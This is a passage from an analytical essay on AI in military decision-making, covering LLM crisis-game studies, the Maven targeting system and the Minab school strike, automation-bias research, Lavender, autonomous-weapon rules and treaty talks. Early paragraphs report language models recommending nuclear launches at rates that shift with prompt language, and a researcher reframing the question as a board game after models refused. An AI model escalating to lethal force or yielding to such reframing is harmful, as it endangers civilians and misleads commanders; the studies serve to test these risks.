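Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, using four exercises from university courses. They gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent, about what random choice among three to six options would produce. Both students and models chose harsher actions as the crises went on, and severity rose most steeply for Gemini and Claude. The students were not experienced leaders, so disagreement with them does not prove that a model was wrong.

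The most useful findings concern consistency, because we can assess it without knowing the right answer. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who gives both answers on the same facts must be wrong at least once, unless the two options are equally good. People are inconsistent too, and without human answers to the same questions we cannot tell whether the models were less consistent.

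A machine's choices can also change for reasons that should not matter. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country with nuclear weapons on the last move of a game against a country without them. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. In a version where the country was about to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When an added instruction told it to reason in English, it launched in 93 percent of the English runs. Four other models launched in at least 87 percent of runs of that version, whatever the language. An officer's judgement may vary with lack of sleep, but his superiors know to look for that and would be less likely to suspect the language of a prompt.

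That experiment also shows how much a game's setting can determine its result. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game whose leaders expected to win. A model that launches under those instructions may be playing the game as asked. We cannot infer how often it would recommend a launch to a real government, which would give it different instructions and far more information.

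None of these studies proposed letting language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues were more concerned that models would influence the assessments and options leaders receive, and that advisers who readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal. A model could then contribute to a commander's error without having authority to decide.

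## Human approval of targets that machines propose

Armies already use software that influences lethal decisions but has no authority to fire. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the American military. A person approves each attack, but how much that approval protects anyone depends on whether the person can find out what the software has missed.

### From data to an approved target

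The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch.

According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and now uses more. Its sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around anything in the pictures that looks like a target, and analysts confirm or correct its labels. Language models summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of these detections.

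In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) explained that commanders can then ask for lists of a certain kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. For each target, Maven proposes aircraft or missiles and compares how soon each could strike, how far it would travel and how much fuel it would need. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The system can then process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

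Staff used to do this work on eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said they had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. An army could use the time it saves to study each target more closely or to attack more targets.

In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS called a tenfold increase over what had been possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that commanders were using such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

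Maven also needs far fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had drawn on more than 2,000. Such exercises measure output better than they measure mistakes, because no real civilians live in the buildings.

A cell with 20 people always on duty works 480 person-hours a day. If it handles 1,000 targets a day, each gets about 29 minutes of one person's time for everything from detection to the choice of weapon. With 2,000 people on duty, each target could get 48 hours. The United States has not said how many people reviewed the targets in Iran, and staff had prepared many of them years earlier, so the real figures may be very different.

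Working faster with fewer people raises the harm from a bad database even if the warheads stay the same. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 percent of the entries in a target database are wrong. An army that reviews 100 entries a day, catches 80 percent of the wrong ones and attacks every target it approves will make one wrong attack every five days. If it reviews 1,000 a day and its hurried reviewers catch only 20 percent of the wrong ones, it will make eight wrong attacks a day. That is 40 times as many, because the army reviews ten times as many entries and each wrong one is four times as likely to be approved. If the army takes a week to find the errors in the database, it will have made 56 wrong attacks instead of one or two.

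### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, used a building that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016 Iranians fenced the building off from the base, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had been visible online for years.

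The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the American military's main target database, still classified the building as part of the base. An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not linked to the target database, so commanders never saw the note, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which drew on a Los Angeles Times report. Analysts reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual work, and its automated replacement is years late.

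Officers at Central Command reportedly prepared coordinates from the old classification without checking it against recent images. Military lawyers normally examine such targets too, but Just Security pointed out that a legal review based on the same classification could not have exposed the mistake. The military also has target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it for the school.

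Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that critical databases did contain more general warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

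The missiles hit the school on the morning of February 28, the first day of the war, when between 170 and 264 pupils were there. Just Security reported three missiles. After the first, the principal moved the children to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted two. The missiles were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that only the United States is known to have used in this war.

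According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base next door. The Tomahawks therefore seem to have hit where they were aimed, and a less accurate weapon might have missed the children. On a plain reading of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the strike was not an unintended engagement, because commanders had chosen the building.

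Counts of the dead differ. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. Iranian authorities reported 168 dead, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), but the groups they listed (66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents) add up to only 150. Cohen attributed a much higher count, 168 children and 14 adults, to Iranian state media. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reported that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that the UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. These two counts are probably the best available because they are the most detailed and nearly agree.

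On March 7, President Trump blamed Iran for the strike without offering evidence, ProPublica reported. But within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

### People, old data or software

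Early reports blamed people for the strike. On March 11 the New York Times quoted officials who thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and called the strike "human error in wartime". A week later Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the base was a fixed target, probably from a list the military had compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. His sources thought software might even have prevented the strike, because comparing old and new satellite pictures, or searching the internet, would have revealed the school.

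In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) placed Minab in a series of mistaken American strikes. Two earlier ones were in Afghanistan, where a 2015 strike killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

In September Bloomberg published a fuller account, based on people involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and changes to their role.

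These accounts are compatible on most points. The old classification explains why the military thought the building was a base, and too much trust in Maven may explain why nobody questioned this on the day. But the accounts don't establish whether Maven helped to cause the deaths. It did if staff took its recommendation as a sign that someone had checked the site. If planners would have attacked every listed Guard facility in Minab on the first morning anyway, it only saved them time.

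We can't settle this from public evidence. The Pentagon has not disclosed how long anyone looked at the school's entry, whether Maven's screen displayed the age of the data, or which commanders set the warnings aside. Nearly all the sources are anonymous, and some may want to blame the software for their own decisions, or blame the analysts for what the software did. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is consistent with Bloomberg's account, but it doesn't show whether the person had any real chance of noticing the mistake.

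An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April. Stewart and Ali reported in July that members of Congress wanted it published (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). On November 26, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. An official told Cohen that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

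The delay may have kept the military from learning. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant intelligence, but by early July nobody had asked it to do so for Minab. One official said the formal investigation was meant to replace that review. Only a handful of officers could read the interviews with people involved in the strike, although other commanders were still attacking Iran. McNamara's premise about learning holds only if an army tells the people who might repeat a mistake what went wrong. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than whether people or machines decide.

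Palantir and the military made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and must refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike.

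These changes address the missing information and might well have saved the school. But Maven still cannot correct the main database, so the same error could recur through another program that uses it. New warnings will also do little good if hurried commanders ignore them, as they reportedly did in February.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

American planners made a similar mistake in 1999 without modern AI. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to force its troops out of Kosovo, and the CIA proposed an attack on the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade. Its officers had the street address and estimated the building's position from the numbering on nearby streets. The building they identified was actually the Chinese embassy, a few hundred metres from the headquarters. On the night of May 7 an American B-2 bomber hit the embassy with satellite-guided bombs, killing three Chinese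 journalists.

George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that July that the military's checks should have caught the error but did not. The embassy had moved to the site in 1996, and the databases that planners used to avoid embassies and hospitals did not have its new location. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target and called colleagues before the attack but failed to stop it. China rejected this explanation and maintained that the bombing was deliberate.

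Both mistakes got through several reviews because the reviewers relied on outdated records. In both cases somebody had noticed a problem, but the organisation had no dependable way of halting when someone had doubts. Minab could therefore have happened without automation.

The most obvious difference is speed. NATO struck about 900 targets in its 78-day campaign, fewer than the United States struck in one day in Iran. An officer with doubts in 1999 had several days to call people about one building, while an equally conscientious officer in 2026 might have had hundreds to think about before morning.

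The errors also had different sources. The CIA did not normally choose bombing targets, and the embassy was the only one it proposed in that campaign, so its improvised method for locating a building was unlikely to have affected the other 900 targets. The error at Minab was in the database that the military uses for all its targets, where the same neglect could have affected many other entries. However, software can now compare every entry with recent images and public maps, which no staff in 1999 could have done by hand.

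### How people treat a machine's advice

Bloomberg's sources described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in aviation and medicine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested it on a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers.

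The participants' use of the advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience tended slightly to distrust the machine. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more trusting. But the participants were ordinary adults who faced no consequences for mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence of the pattern than of its strength among targeting officers.

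*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) used a task closer to a lethal decision. The 558 participants viewed a rapid series of images, decided which ones contained enemies and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, which made their final choices substantially less accurate than their first ones. The images were deliberately hard to judge, and uncertain people have good reason to seek advice, but participants gave too much weight to a robot that had given them no evidence it was reliable.

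Training does not reliably solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the doctors given correct advice. The trial was small, but the doctors were working in their own field and had about 12 minutes per case.

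In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In the first of three experiments, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 when they were wrong. Access also made people more confident, even when they had made errors. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the pattern.

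On those figures, an assistant would improve average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time. Automation bias is therefore hard for an organisation to notice. An army that adopts good targeting software may see its overall error rate fall and conclude that its reviewers are doing well, even though they have stopped catching the software's mistakes.

There is less evidence from real operations. In 2019 American special forces raided the home of the Islamic State's leader in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that image-recognition software from Project Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said the men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second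 review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but a person judged too quickly who was in it.

Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's software arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced civilian harm. The military keeps secret which strikes Maven contributed to, so this does not prove that Maven increased the harm. Airwars described later strikes in Iraq on targets that the US military said it had identified with Maven's help. Local reports said up to three civilians died, and the Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty.

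### Twenty seconds

The best-known claim about how quickly people approve a machine's proposals concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people, rather than buildings, as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers said that Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

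One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each person and approved dozens a day. Often the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups did not have women in their ranks. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 10 percent were wrong, and then let staff use the lists without examining the underlying data.

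The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Both sides agree that Israel had a database that analysts used when choosing targets. The 20-second figure comes from one man's memory of his own work, though other officers also described the checks as superficial. Israel has published no records of approval times, and its reply describes what the rules required, not how long analysts took. Twenty seconds may have been typical of the whole system or only of one unit in its busiest weeks.

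If the officers were right about the numbers, reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would have taken one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The officers said the people wrongly marked included men who shared a name with a militant or used a telephone that had once belonged to one. Checking the target's sex could not detect either mistake. Even a 20-minute check would have missed them if the analyst had looked only at the data that caused the software's error.

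### When approval catches an error

Reviewers need time, but how much an army can give them depends on the target. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes. The building in Minab had stood in the same place for decades, and the military could have postponed that one strike by a day and lost little. Commanders could therefore set a minimum review time for fixed targets without slowing attacks on mobile ones. They would have to avoid filling the first night's list with fixed targets just because those are the easiest to prepare.

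Extra time is useful only if the reviewer has another source to consult. At Minab, an officer who spent a whole day on the database entry would have learned nothing, while five minutes with a recent satellite picture might have revealed the playground. More reviewers relying on the same entry would not have helped either.

The second source could be a program that searches public maps for schools and hospitals near every target. It would use different information from the military's database and work without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Maven's new checks partly do this. But if planners treat a search that finds nothing as proof that no school or hospital is there, they will have moved their trust from one program to another, and some schools will be missing from the public maps too.

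The order in which people see information also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Participants were less accurate when they saw its incorrect advice before making their own judgement than when they judged first. An army could apply this by asking an analyst to identify a building from pictures before revealing that Maven has listed it as a naval base. That would take longer, so it makes most sense for attacks that would kill many people if the identification were wrong.

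Finally, a reviewer has to be free to refuse. Formal permission is not enough if refusing takes more work or damages a career. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who also had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, while bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. A targeting officer who must write a report for every rejection but only click to approve is in much the same position as the participants who had to make corrections.

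Pressure from above can be stronger still. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, contradicting President Trump. The defense secretary later fired the agency's director. Senior leaders held back the agency's review of Minab, and one of Cohen's sources said they wanted to avoid a repeat of the 2025 episode. Officers who saw what happened to the director may hesitate to tell a commander that a target he wants is a school.

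Armies could test whether human reviewers catch false targets instead of assuming that they do. Airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting staff could likewise mix known false targets into its queue, with a secure block on attacking them, and count how many the reviewers approve. If the reviewers approve nine in ten, they catch only one wrong decision in ten, and the army should plan its attacks almost as if nobody were reviewing the targets.

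## Rules on delegation and responsibility for mistakes

People approved the attack on the school in Minab, so a rule that a person must approve every attack would not have prevented it. Such a rule reduces harm only if the person notices the mistake. A rule that confines a weapon to a small area, or lets it attack only a few times, reduces the harm per decision even if nobody notices the mistake. Most laws and policies on autonomous weapons mix the two kinds of rule, and governments agree more easily that a person should be present than on limits to the weapon.

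### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and many supporters of a treaty have since adopted it. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) that rival phrases, including the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", express much the same wish to keep people involved in the use of force. Governments disagree about how and when people should exercise this control, but in 2019 an expert group of states affirmed 11 guiding principles, one of which is that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

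Horowitz and Scharre proposed a more exact standard for human control in 2015. A person must make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful. Engineers must have tested the weapon, and the army must have trained the person to use it. They warned against setting the standard higher than armies have ever met. For example, a gun crew firing over a hill cannot see what the shell will hit, yet few people think the crew has lost control of the gun.

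By this standard, the officers who approved the Minab strike lacked meaningful control, because they decided consciously but on false information. But they presumably thought they were well informed, and a standard that people can unknowingly fail is a poor guide on the day of an attack. It is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can more easily check whether a drone's software will stop it from leaving a marked area than whether an officer understood what he was approving.

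### Limits on a single activation

Boulanin and colleagues wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They start from the fact that an autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger its attacks, so the person who activates it doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The law requires that person to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them.

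They recommend three kinds of control. An army can limit the weapon's type of target, task, area, time of use and effects, and make sure that people can switch it off. It can choose or control the place, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. It can also have someone supervise the weapon and intervene. In 2021 the Red Cross added a limit on the scale of use, which could include the number of attacks. It also called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

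An example with invented numbers shows how each limit works. A commander releases 40 drones, each able to attack once, over 100 square kilometres to destroy military vehicles. He believes an enemy column is there, but it has left. The software would mistake 50 of the civilian vehicles in the area for military ones, and the drones come across ten of these an hour. With no limits, the drones make 40 wrong attacks in four hours. If each attack kills three people, his decision causes 120 deaths.

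| Limit | Wrong attacks | Deaths | What would defeat the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 120 | – |
| Target type: tanks only (the software would mistake 5 vehicles for tanks) | 5 | 15 | Software that confuses more vehicles with tanks |
| Area: 10 square kilometres, with vehicles evenly spread | 5 | 15 | A busy road through the area, or faulty navigation |
| Duration: 30 minutes | 5 | 15 | Drones that find vehicles faster |
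| Number: 5 attacks | 5 | 15 | A commander who keeps renewing permission |
| Effects: a warhead that kills one person instead of three | 40 | 40 | Crowded vehicles |
| Place: only where there are no civilians | 0 | 0 | A false belief that no civilians are there |
| Supervision: an officer stops the drones after 12 minutes | 2 | 6 | A lost radio link, or an officer who trusts the software |

The cap on the number of attacks is the most dependable restriction, because it works no matter what the commander got wrong or how badly the software performs. A time limit is weaker against a fast weapon. If the drones found 80 vehicles an hour, they could make all 40 attacks within the half hour. Supervision gives one of the best results in the table when it works, but it offers no protection if it fails. The restriction on place depends on the commander's knowledge of the area, and this commander's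 information has already proved out of date.

Limits also hinder a commander who is right. If 30 enemy tanks had been there, a cap of five attacks would have forced him to activate the weapon six times, and some tanks might have escaped in between. But each pause would have given him a chance to check what the drones had hit. A commander who renews permission eight times without checking will cause the same 40 wrong attacks as one with no cap.

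### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to a weapon's design, and a commander may be able to meet it by using judgment once, when switching the weapon on.

The directive also contains a limit on harm. According to the Department of Defense, testing and training must give enough confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and will otherwise stop or request input from the operator. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. The 40 drones in the example could kill 120 people without breaching it if the commander had intended them to search 100 square kilometres for four hours.

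The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires two rounds of senior approval for most of them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, before formal development begins, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second, before the military fields the weapon. In the first round they check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that engineers have a plan to test it. In the second they check that the weapon has passed realistic tests, including against an enemy's countermeasures, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The testing has to meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", which is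 the closest the directive comes to the idea that a more powerful weapon needs more care.

Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships by hitting objects, such as incoming missiles, in sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles by hitting objects
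- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense because a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to react, and a missile that gets through could kill everyone on a ship. Yet the Patriots that killed three friendly airmen in 2003 were defending troops in a similar role. Exempt weapons still go through the Pentagon's ordinary testing and purchasing rules. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for any weapon, but the requirement on human judgement still applies.

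An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially". That test is awkward for software that engineers retrain every time the enemy changes its camouflage. Reviewing the weapon after every retraining would leave troops with outdated software, but if retraining never led to a review, the weapon could gradually become very different from the one officials approved.

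Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. According to a 2019 report for Congress cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through it in the seven years since the first directive. Asked in January 2023 whether any had, an official said he could not comment on individual weapons. Tan reads the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has never stated this directly. Tan also writes that the maker of the Altius drone reportedly requires an operator to approve each attack, although the drone could carry out the whole mission alone. A policy change could therefore make some weapons autonomous without new engineering.

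The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive, but no public report of one had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies. After the update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties when they use AI, but it does not address who is responsible for a wrong attack.

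DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Gallego asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He also warned that a mistake could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. Commanders therefore have a practical reason to avoid such mistakes, in addition to the moral one.

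O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that another senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the Senate's defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. Like the promises about nuclear weapons, it concerns who decides. It would settle whom to question after an attack, but would not limit how much harm one approval can do.

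### A command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct American forces, such as Central Command in the war with Iran.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a planning memo of November 30 that Vincent obtained. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command working at a basic level by October 1. A new combatant command needs a law from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's stated mission is to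 build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

Hegseth also wants the command to have "service-like authorities", such as the Army's and Navy's powers to buy equipment. Under Directive 3000.09, it is mostly the services that develop and test weapons, and combatant commanders who use them in the ways testers and senior officials approved. Special Operations Command already does both. An organisation that buys a weapon and then fights with it learns about faults sooner, but may be slow to admit that it bought something faulty. The senior review would remain an outside check, at least for weapons that need it.

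A single headquarters could make shared errors worse or help contain them. If it bought one program for every drone in the armed forces, the same fault could appear in all of them on the same day. But it would also be the obvious place to collect reports of faults and to order every unit to stop. The memo, as Vincent described it, does not show which outcome is more likely.

### Anthropic's contract limits

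A company that supplies software can also use its contract to limit how the software is used. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, reports that in January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

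Amodei said at the time that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that the best current models were not reliable enough to run them. His objection was about error rates, so better models could in principle remove it. The Pentagon's spokesman said that the department did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that no company should dictate its operational decisions. The two sides therefore held similar views on what the military should do in 2026, but disagreed over who should decide and what would happen if the military changed its mind.

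The Pentagon reasonably worried that if a company could block the use of a program troops rely on in the middle of a war, the result might be a missed attack and dead soldiers. NSPM-11 later made it policy that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. But "lawful use" is a loose limit, because no American statute bans fully autonomous weapons in general and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

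On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. He had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results:

- On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. According to Isenberg (2026), in *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court*, she called it retaliation against protected speech and "arbitrary and capricious".
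- On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk covered by a 2018 law on government purchasing.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

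Even if Anthropic wins the dispute, its contract will do little to reduce the harm from wrong attacks. The contract covers only one supplier, and the Pentagon can buy a model from another, perhaps a less reliable one. On an ordinary reading, a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" also permits a program that only proposes targets. The dispute may matter more for its effect on other suppliers. A company that sees a rival lose its military business may not disclose its doubts about reliability, although its engineers know the software's faults better than anyone in the Pentagon does.

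### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and booby traps. The United Nations had set a target of 2026 for a binding international agreement. The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November for their seventh review conference. They take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

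Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted to add a legally binding protocol to the convention. They argued that governments had not written the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The legal news site Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol by 2028, but a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

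Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary standards. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed in the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. Early on Saturday, the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" and offered to negotiate "an instrument", leaving its legal force to be decided later. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

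The convention's expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks its supporters will now have to work outside the convention.

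The loss of the words "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than the loss of "negotiate". A voluntary text that capped the area, time and number of attacks could do more to change how some armies use their drones than a binding text that only restated the need for human responsibility, which would change very little. The group can still put limits into its draft, but it is no longer instructed to, and Russia and the United States can each veto any limit it proposes.

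Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have a precedent for negotiating outside the convention. In the 1990s, a group of governments disappointed by similar talks negotiated their own ban on anti-personnel landmines. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have since left because they decided they might need mines against an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members for the same reason, especially after the drone war in Ukraine.

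### Whether anyone answers for a machine's mistake

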